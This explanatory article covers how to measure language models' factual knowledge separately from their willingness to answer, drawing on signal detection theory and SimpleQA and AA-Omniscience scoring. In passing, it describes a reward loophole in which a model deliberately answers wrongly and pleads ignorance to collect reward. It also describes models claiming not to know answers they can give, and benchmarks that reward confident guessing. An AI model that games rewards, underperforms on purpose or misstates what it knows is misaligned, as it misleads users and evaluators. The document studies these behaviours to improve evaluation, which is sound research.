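# Separating what a language model knows from what it is willing to assert

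## Knowledge, confidence and willingness to answer

Most estimates of how much a language model knows come from asking it hundreds or thousands of factual questions and counting the right answers. But models sometimes reply "I don't know", and from that reply alone a tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding it. To separate the two cases, a test has to measure what a model knows apart from how willing it is to answer. Whether knowledge and willingness to answer are independent is an open question, and the answer affects how to interpret almost any test of knowledge, hallucination or honesty.

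### What can lie behind an "I don't know"

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, but a model might reply that it does not know.

The obvious explanation is ignorance. The training text never mentioned the gig, or mentioned it so rarely that training left no usable trace.

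A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage, or could answer a question that came directly after the passage's opening. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions named one part of the fact, such as a band, and asked for the other, such as a club, and two did the reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of facts without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Across models, writing out such reasoning let a model recall 40–65% of the facts it had stored but could not produce directly.

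Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first word or word fragment of the right answer and let them continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one fragment. Because the cue reveals part of the answer, a corrected error may be a well-informed guess. Sok and colleagues therefore call these errors "cue-recoverable" and test separately whether the model had the fact.

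A third possibility is that the model comes up with the correct answer, "Oasis", but has too little confidence in it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it did not know the answers to about 18% of the questions. When asked those questions directly, it got 82% of them right. On the questions whose answers they said they did not know, Gemini 3 Flash got 77% right and GPT 5.2 got 54%. Guessing does not reach such rates on open-ended trivia, so the models did know more than half of the answers they said they did not know.

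Finally, a model may withhold an answer deliberately, because instructions or training have made silence pay. Park and colleagues ran into a version of this when they designed a reward for self-knowledge. If the reward depends only on whether the model's claim to know matches its result, a model can collect all of it by answering wrongly on purpose and pleading ignorance every time. They closed the loophole by rewarding correctness as well: two points for a right answer with a claim to know, one for a right answer with a claim of ignorance, one for a wrong answer with a claim of ignorance, and none for a wrong answer with a claim to know. (Whether deliberate withholding amounts to lying is a separate matter.)

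Ignorance and doubt also have different remedies, since more training data helps only with ignorance. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognise what it does and does not know, and self-expression, its ability to put what it knows into its answers, and a model can fail at either.

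Abstention is declining to give a specific answer, and should be distinguished from refusal, which is rejecting a request as harmful. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, groups the two together and lists three grounds for abstaining: the question has no answer, the model's confidence is too low, or the question or answer conflicts with human values. Only the first two concern knowledge. The third can apply even when the model is certain of the answer, as when it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent.

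### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. From the final activations the model computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, a function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, and the system draws the next token from them. A token *i* with logit *s*ᵢ gets the probability

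pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

When there are only two possible answers, such as YES and NO, their probabilities depend on the logit margin, which is the difference between their logits. At T = 1, a margin of zero gives each answer a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 in favour of YES gives YES a probability of 88%.

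A model generates an abstention the same way it generates an answer. After the Boardwalk question, the token that begins "Oasis" competes with the tokens that begin other bands' names and with the "I" of "I don't know". Training can make "I don't know" more or less likely regardless of what the model has stored, so the phrase isn't guaranteed to reflect the model's memory.

The probabilities do help predict whether an answer will be right. Sok and colleagues measured how evenly the probability spreads over candidate tokens at each position in an answer. In the model they examined position by position, the spread was widest at the first token. In all 16 models, the spread at that token helped predict whether the answer was correct, with an AUC between about 0.6 and 0.85 on the English tests. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a right answer) scores above a randomly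 chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A language model learns to predict text in pre-training, where it picks up most of its facts. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and then using reinforcement learning, in which a reward, often based on human ratings, makes some kinds of reply more frequent. Testers nearly always work with the post-trained model. A developer who rewards caution can in principle raise the rate of "I don't know" without removing any facts from the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared post-trained models with their pre-trained versions on identical prompts, in a task of telling AI-written texts from human ones, and concluded that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

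### Two tests, four outcomes

A response is correct if it gives the expected answer, wrong if it gives a different specific answer, and an abstention if it gives none. For borderline cases, *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs graders to count "I am not sure", "I can't say" and replies that point out a flaw in the question as abstentions, but not answers that lack sufficient caveats. Graders may also need a label for partly correct answers.

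In a forced-answer test the model must answer every question. In a free-answer test it may abstain. A tester who runs both on the same questions can place each question in one of four cells:

| | Right if forced | Wrong if forced |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers when free** | correct answer | wrong answer |
| **Abstains when free** | withheld knowledge, plus lucky guesses | well-placed abstention |

The table assumes that a model that does answer gives the same answer in both tests. Sampling and changes of prompt can make the answers differ.

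Psychologists worked out this design for human memory. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes a person who retrieves a best candidate answer, assesses the probability that it is right, and volunteers it only if that probability passes a preset level. The paper gives the example of a witness who remembers very little of an event but can tell perfectly which of her recollections are correct. She does badly if she has to answer every question, but if she can say "I don't remember", she reports little and all of it is true. Being allowed to stay silent doesn't help a witness who remembers just as little but has no idea which parts to trust.

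A count of omitted answers doesn't show why people omitted them. Beaman, Hanczakowski and Jones (2014), in *The effects of distraction on metacognition and metacognition on distraction*, note that people may omit an answer because they can't retrieve it from memory, because they have less confidence in the answer they're considering, or because they apply a stricter standard for reporting it. The researchers ask each question first with a "don't know" option and then without one, and finally ask for a confidence rating.

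### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory makes this account quantitative. It developed in psychophysics, where experimenters wanted to separate how well an observer detects a faint signal from how readily the observer reports one. For a language model, the equivalent task is detecting which of its own answers are right. The model's confidence tends to be higher on questions it would get right than on those it would get wrong, but the two ranges overlap. The model answers when its confidence passes a threshold.

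Let H be the share of questions that the model answers among those it would get right, and F the share that it answers among those it would get wrong. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from two assumptions. The first is that confidence on the would-be-wrong questions follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that confidence on the would-be-right questions follows the same curve shifted up by d′. The second is that the model answers whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold t. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t, so z(H) − z(F) = d′, the distance between the curves. This distance measures discrimination, with 0 meaning none. Similarly, c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2 = t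 − d′/2, which is the height of the threshold above the midpoint between the curves. The model is cautious when c is positive and permissive when c is negative.

Psychologists call this the type-2 form of the theory, because the observer judges its own answers rather than an outside stimulus. The theory can serve as a measuring framework without assuming that a model literally contains two bell curves and a cut-off. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, uses it this way and says explicitly that it is not a model of how language models process information. There is some evidence, though, that confidence drives the decision to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 questions with the option to abstain, modelled the probability of abstention as a function of confidence and question difficulty, and used the fit to estimate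 the implicit threshold at which each model switched between answering and abstaining.

For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, would each get 60 of 100 questions right if forced to answer. A has H = 0.80 and F = 0.30, so it answers 48 of the 60 questions it would get right and 12 of the 40 it would get wrong, and abstains on the other 40. B has H = 0.50 and F = 0.086, so it gives 30 right answers and about 3 wrong ones, and abstains on about 67 questions. Both models have a d′ of about 1.37 (0.84 + 0.52 for A and 0 + 1.37 for B), but their thresholds differ, with c = −0.16 for A and 0.68 for B.

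A and B know the same amount and are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But if accuracy means correct answers as a share of all questions, A scores 48% and B 30%, which wrongly suggests that A knows much more. The gap arises because B is less willing to answer, and withholds 30 right answers where A withholds 12.

Other models could match B's 30% for different reasons. C in the table has the same discrimination and threshold as A but less knowledge. D has as much knowledge as A and B but no discrimination between its right and wrong answers, so it gives a random half of each.

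| Model | Right if forced | H | F | d′ | c | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 1.37 | 0.68 | 30 | 3 | 67 |
| C | 38 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 30 | 19 | 51 |
| D | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Real models can also get similar scores while behaving in opposite ways. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a test of whether models call an outside tool when they should and only then. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it was needed, while Phi called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

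If a model gives no wrong answers, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before dividing, so that 0 out of 40 becomes 0.5/41, or about 0.012. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses this correction.

A more serious problem is that the two curves seldom have the same width, which makes d′ change with the threshold. Cacioli tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 168,000 trials, measuring confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. In all 42 conditions, confidence varied more on right answers than on wrong ones, and the estimated ratio of the smaller spread to the larger was mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratio were 0.6 and model A tightened its threshold until F fell to 0.086, its calculated d′ would rise from 1.37 to about 1.70 even though its discrimination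 had not changed.

The threshold measure is also ambiguous. If a model became more confident about everything while its threshold for answering stayed the same, more of its answers would pass, H and F would both rise, and c would fall just as if the threshold had dropped. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, raises this objection to the type-2 theory and prefers to express the threshold as a stated probability of being right. That works only if stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are actually right. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, show that calibration is separate from discrimination by imagining someone who discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated, reporting 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one.

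Goldsmith and his opponents in that debate agree that a test in which people may decline to answer needs at least three numbers. The first is knowledge, the share of questions the model gets right when it must answer, adjusted for guessing. The second is discrimination, how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which d′ and AUC both measure. The third is the threshold, how confident the model must be before it answers.

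## What benchmark scores can and cannot separate

Published benchmark results rarely contain all three of these numbers. Many leaderboards show only accuracy, which is 30% for models B, C and D. Fuller reports count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These counts distinguish B from C and D, but they are nearly identical for C and D, even though D would get 60 questions right if forced to answer and C only 38.

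### Two numbers for three unknowns

The shares in a tally add up to 100%, so any two of them fix the third, and the tally carries only two independent numbers. Let K be the share of questions that the model would get right if it had to answer them all. H and F are, as before, the shares it answers among the questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. If the model gives the same answers whether or not it may abstain, then

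correct = K × H

wrong = (1 − K) × F

and abstentions make up the rest. These are two equations with three unknowns. Bringing in d′ and c doesn't help, because they are only H and F in other units.

The equations do limit K to a range. Its minimum is the share of correct answers, which is the value K takes if the model would get every abstained question wrong. Its maximum is 100% minus the share of wrong answers, which is the value K takes if the model would get every abstained question right. For any K in between, some pair of H and F reproduces the tally exactly. The range is as wide as the abstention rate, so the more often a model abstains, the less we can infer from its tally about what it knows.

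### The SimpleQA comparison

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, in October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company's trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer that should not change over time. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. Most questions also had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, which makes the test harder than ordinary trivia. A ChatGPT classifier compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even when it is hedged, as in a reply that names the right footballer and then adds a wrong one, "but I am not totally sure". OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

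A year later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of the company's models on this test. The first three rows below give OpenAI's figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 46% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
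| Net score | −4 | −51 |
| Possible range of forced accuracy | 22–74% | 24–25% |

Accuracy on attempted questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and wrong answers, which is 22/48 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24/99 for o4-mini. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which is 26/78 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75/76 for o4-mini.

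o4-mini has slightly higher plain accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but does far worse on every other score. For most uses gpt-5-thinking-mini is clearly the better model, since it makes about a third as many errors and gives almost as many right answers. But we can't tell from these scores which model knows more. o4-mini answered nearly every question, so its forced accuracy must be close to 24%, while that of gpt-5-thinking-mini could be anywhere from slightly lower to three times as high.

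The top of that range is hard to believe. At 74%, the model would have answered every question it was going to get wrong, while withholding 70% of the answers it was going to get right. It is reasonable to assume that a model chooses which questions to answer at least as well as a coin toss would, so that H is no smaller than F. The questions it attempts are then at least as rich in right answers as the test as a whole, and its forced accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on attempted questions. This lowers the ceiling for gpt-5-thinking-mini from 74% to 46%, but very different models still fit the same tally:

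| Forced accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.57 | −0.39 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 46% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.05 |

The top row describes a model that knows about as much as o4-mini and is good at recognising its own errors, and the bottom row one that knows nearly twice as much but abstains at random.

Only another measurement can decide between them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeated the comparison and also told both models to guess when unsure, which raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8%, just past o4-mini's 20.2%. That is close to the bottom of the range that GPT-5-mini's own tally allowed. (o4-mini had scored 20.6% before the instruction. It answered more questions and got fewer right, so its answers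 must have changed a little between runs, and the bounds are only approximate.)

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released a benchmark in November 2025 that gives wrong answers and abstentions as much prominence as right ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. The aim was questions that only an expert could answer, each with one short, exact answer. One asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. (The answer is 24.8.)

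The models work without web search or other tools. The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives each reply one of four grades. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is graded correct, "25" partially correct, and "28.0" incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the reply is graded "not attempted".

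The grader's rules for classifying answers affect the tally. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet, and the model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This reply counts as not attempted, but it might well count as wrong under SimpleQA's rule on hedged contradictions. In another example, "1.5" is marked incorrect because the software version was 1.5.0. Tallies from two tests with different grading rules are not directly comparable, even if the questions are equally hard.

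From the grades, Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

They called the last one the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis now calls it the net score. It runs from −100 to 100. Three scores might seem enough for three unknowns, but any two of them determine the third:

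net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

with accuracy and the net score in percentage points and the hallucination rate as a fraction (0.57 for 57%). So the three scores still amount to two independent numbers, and they leave the same gap as the tally.

Of the 36 models tested at launch, only three scored above zero, so the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Its accuracy was 36%, and the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports a hallucination rate of 48%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting were more accurate, at 39% each, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. GPT-5's rates work out to a net score of about −10.

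Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and taken fourth place, but that no model came close to doing so. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

Jackson and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of the knowledge stored in a model, so they class Claude 4.5 Haiku, with an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, as having lower knowledge and higher reliability. But Haiku answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and gave no answer, or only a partial one, to about 62%. Its forced accuracy, meaning its accuracy if it had to answer every question, could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 78%, or at most 42% if it was no worse than random at choosing which questions to answer. GPT-5's forced accuracy must be between 39% and 51%. Haiku probably does know less, since it could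 match GPT-5 only if it chose which questions to skip almost at random, but the scores alone don't establish this.

Models have improved so much since then that Artificial Analysis has had to revise the test. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others. The new version also uses a different grading model, and the company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

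Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in early December 2026, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Those wrong answers made up about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%.

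### Why the hallucination rate does not measure caution

The hallucination rate leaves out every question a model gets right, so each model's rate covers a different set of questions. These figures therefore don't show that Claude Fable 5.2 is reckless and LFM3-1.7B careful. Fable's set is about 630 of the 3,000 questions, presumably among the hardest. For a small model that knows few of the answers, the set is almost the whole test. A small model that got 5% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 8% would be wrong on 7.6% of all questions. Fable is wrong on about 12%, a modest difference given that it gets 79% right.

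A model may also find it easier to recognise that it doesn't know something when it knows nothing about the subject. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust its answer. A similar effect could explain LFM3-1.7B's low rate, but so could post-training that rewards "I don't know", and the published scores fit either explanation.

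Knowledge affects the rate even when discrimination and the threshold stay fixed. In terms of K, H and F,

hallucination rate = (1 − K)F / (1 − KH)

Take a model with H = 0.80 and F = 0.30, like model A in the previous section. If it would get 10% of the questions right when forced to answer, its hallucination rate is 29%. If it would get 60% right, the rate is 23%, and at 90% it is 11%. The model is equally cautious in all three cases. The rate falls because the model withholds more right answers, which count in the rate's denominator.

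A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. Fable's scores correspond to roughly 2,370 right answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 abstentions or partial answers. If a new version correctly answered 30 of the questions Fable abstained on and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but the hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% (360/630) to 60% (360/600).

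This matters for at least one prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an overall score for language models that gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, the improved version of Fable would get 10.00 Index points from this test, compared with 10.04 for the original. The loss is tiny, but a model should not lose points for answering more questions correctly. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since it would rise from 67 to 68.

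Vague answers also affect the hallucination rate. A model that answers "25" to the coal coke question gets a partially correct grade, which counts in the denominator but not as an error. A model that often rounds its answers could therefore lower its hallucination rate without abstaining more often.

### How a penalty implies a threshold

The net score has a different problem, which is that it favours one particular threshold. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

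p − (1 − p)L

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If t is the threshold on the right-hand side, the penalty is L = t/(1 − t). With no penalty, t is zero and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

A tester can get the same effect by rewarding abstention instead, with 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so the two schemes rank models the same way.

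The penalty for a wrong answer, L, can determine which model scores higher. On OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. They tie when L is about 0.04. At any larger penalty gpt-5-thinking-mini leads, so o4-mini leads only if the tester considers wrong answers almost harmless.

AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt in Jackson and colleagues' paper states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but gives no penalty or threshold. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows this instruction at least as well as one that answers at 51%, yet it gets a lower score. For example, if it abstains on a fifth of the questions and has a 70% chance of being right on each of them, it forgoes 20 × (0.7 − 0.3)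 = 8 points. A low net score can therefore mean that a model knows little, can't recognise its errors, or applied a different threshold from the one the scoring assumes.

The 50% threshold is not obviously right either. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one in three. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, and answering nothing would look less attractive. Many users would presumably want a higher threshold for medical or legal questions.

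### The case against accuracy scoring

Even a test that penalizes wrong answers can mislead, but a test without a penalty has the more basic defect of rewarding guessing over abstaining. Under plain accuracy, an abstention scores zero, while any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can name a date and have a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove more generally that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

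Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination begins in pre-training. A fact such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't infer it from other facts. Under simplified assumptions, they show that a pre-trained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes many examples of people saying "I don't know".

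Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. But "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that developers choose training data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, and that most benchmarks reward guessing. The paper examines ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine give no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may also reward guessing. On its ten-point scale, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

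To demonstrate the incentive, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. In all four models, the safeguard reduced errors but also removed some right answers. Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, while a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer rose by 7 to 23. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, dropped from 49% to 42%, but its score with the penalty rose from 5 to 28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a change that removes far more wrong answers than right ones.

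The experiment establishes that the incentive exists. It is weaker evidence that the incentive explains why models hallucinate, because it doesn't examine how any developer chose a model. The current AA-Omniscience results also suggest that developers can resist the incentive. When Gemini 4 Argon fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time, and Google released it even though most benchmarks still reward guessing.

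### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will be scored, which they call an open rubric. For a net score, the question would come with a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, the model would be told that only fully correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess. They want these notes added to the main benchmarks because separate hallucination tests have little influence when developers compete mostly on other scores.

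Some exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers, with the penalty stated in the instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper accompanied by OpenAI's article of the same name, gives India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. AI testers have also used penalties, but usually without telling the model.

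Telling the model the confidence threshold makes the comparison fairer. When the threshold is hidden, no model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right, as the reversal between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini illustrates. When the threshold is stated, the best policy is always to answer if the chance of being right exceeds it and otherwise abstain. The 2025 paper calls this behavioral calibration. Stating the threshold also removes the conflict between accuracy and caution, since a model can guess freely when the instructions encourage guessing and hold back when they don't. In the 2026 experiments, the double-checking safeguard improved scores at every stated penalty, although at a penalty of zero it did so by choosing the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

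Scoring with stated penalties has several limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People seldom attach a penalty to their questions, so a model could respond perfectly to stated penalties and still bluff in ordinary conversation. A stated penalty also means the model doesn't have to judge the stakes itself. Inventing an elevator's load limit does more harm than inventing an acronym's meaning, and a good assistant should be more careful about the load limit without being told. Sorting every reply into correct, wrong or abstained also leaves no category for "I would guess Oasis, but I'm not sure", which may be the most useful reply.

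Benchmark scores also cannot show why a model answers too often under a stated 75% confidence threshold. The model may be overconfident, or it may estimate its chances of being right well but ignore the threshold.

An open rubric with a single penalty doesn't solve the identification problem either, because it still yields two numbers for three unknowns. Asking the same questions under two different penalties yields four independent numbers. If only the model's threshold changes between the two runs, there are also four unknowns: knowledge, discrimination and the two thresholds. This works only if the two confidence curves have the same width, an assumption that Cacioli's measurements contradict. Setting one penalty to zero removes the need for that assumption when measuring knowledge, because if the model then answers every question, the run measures its forced accuracy directly.

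## Measuring what a model knows but declines to say

A tester can measure how much a model knows but declines to say by asking it the same questions twice, once allowing it to abstain and once requiring an answer. The run with required answers shows how many of the declined questions the model gets right, a number missing from published tallies.

### The forced-free comparison

The two runs sort the questions into four groups. An ordinary tally already contains two of them, the questions the model answered correctly and those it answered wrongly. The forced run splits the questions the model declined into those it gets right when forced to answer and those it gets wrong. After allowing for lucky guesses, the tester can use the number it declined but got right to estimate how much knowledge the model withheld.

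The four cells also give the model's forced accuracy, K, along with H and F, from which a tester can calculate d′ and c.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, ran this comparison on 16 models with SimpleQA. They let the model abstain in the first pass, then repeated only the questions it had declined, with an instruction always to answer. They summarise the result as a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. Working backwards from the published figures, with the same bell-curve assumption that Pan and colleagues make, gives approximate cells for two of the models:

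| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 9% | 34% |
| Declined, right if forced | 17% | 1% |
| Answered, wrong | 6% | 60% |
| Declined, wrong if forced | 68% | 5% |

GPT-4.1 knows more than Claude Sonnet 4, but most of the gap in their accuracy comes from Claude Sonnet 4 withholding roughly two thirds of the answers it could have given. GPT-4.1's plain accuracy is almost four times as high. If both had to answer every question, GPT-4.1 would score about 35% and Claude Sonnet 4 about 26%, though the uncertainty in the index puts Claude Sonnet 4 somewhere between 21% and 29%.

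Repeating only the declined questions saves money, but it assumes that the model would give the same answers to the other questions if it were forced to answer. Forcing an answer to every question is safer. If many answers change between the runs on questions the model never declined, the "declined but right" cell will be unreliable too.

### Correcting for guesses

A blind guess almost never hits the answer to an open question like those in SimpleQA, but on a multiple-choice test it often does. Suppose a model knows the answers to some share of the questions it declined, and when forced guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Then

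accuracy = known share + (1 − known share) / k

and solving for the known share gives

known share = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, an accuracy of 40% on the declined questions means the model knew 20% of them. With two options, the formula simplifies to twice the accuracy minus one.

Examiners have long used the same correction in another form, deducting 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, a simulation of medical exams with five options per question, deducts a quarter of a point. Dividing the resulting score by the number of questions gives the known share above.

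The correction for guessing assumes that knowledge is all or nothing. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, critics have objected to this assumption since the two-option version of the correction appeared in 1920, because examinees often know something without knowing the answer. For example, a model that can always rule out two of four options, and then picks at random, gets 50% right. Its corrected score is one third, although it knows none of the answers outright.

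False beliefs make the estimate too low. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of true/false questions, is confidently wrong about another 40%, and guesses on the remaining 20%. It would score 50% on average, so its estimated known share would be zero.

Even the chance level can be wrong. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects, and 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The formula converts the 39% into a known share of 19%, even though the model never saw the questions.

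Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that sees the question doesn't necessarily use such cues. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, training raised Qwen3-4B's options-only score from 23% to 41%. A reasonable precaution is to show the tested model the options without the questions and use that score in place of 1/k.

### Designing the two runs

Open questions avoid most of these problems but are harder, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Calderon and colleagues compared direct questions, which follow the order of the source text, with reverse questions, which ask for whatever the text names first. When the questions were open, almost all of the 13 models did worse on the reverse ones. GPT-5, for example, could answer direct questions on 83% of the facts it had stored and reverse questions on 74%. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice form,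 where nine models did better on the reverse questions.

The free and forced runs need the same format. If the free run uses open questions and the forced run uses multiple choice, the "declined but right" cell will include many answers that the model could pick from a list but could not have produced. The runs also need to allow the same amount of reasoning, because reasoning helps models recall stored facts. If a model reasons longer when forced, it may find answers that it didn't have when it abstained.

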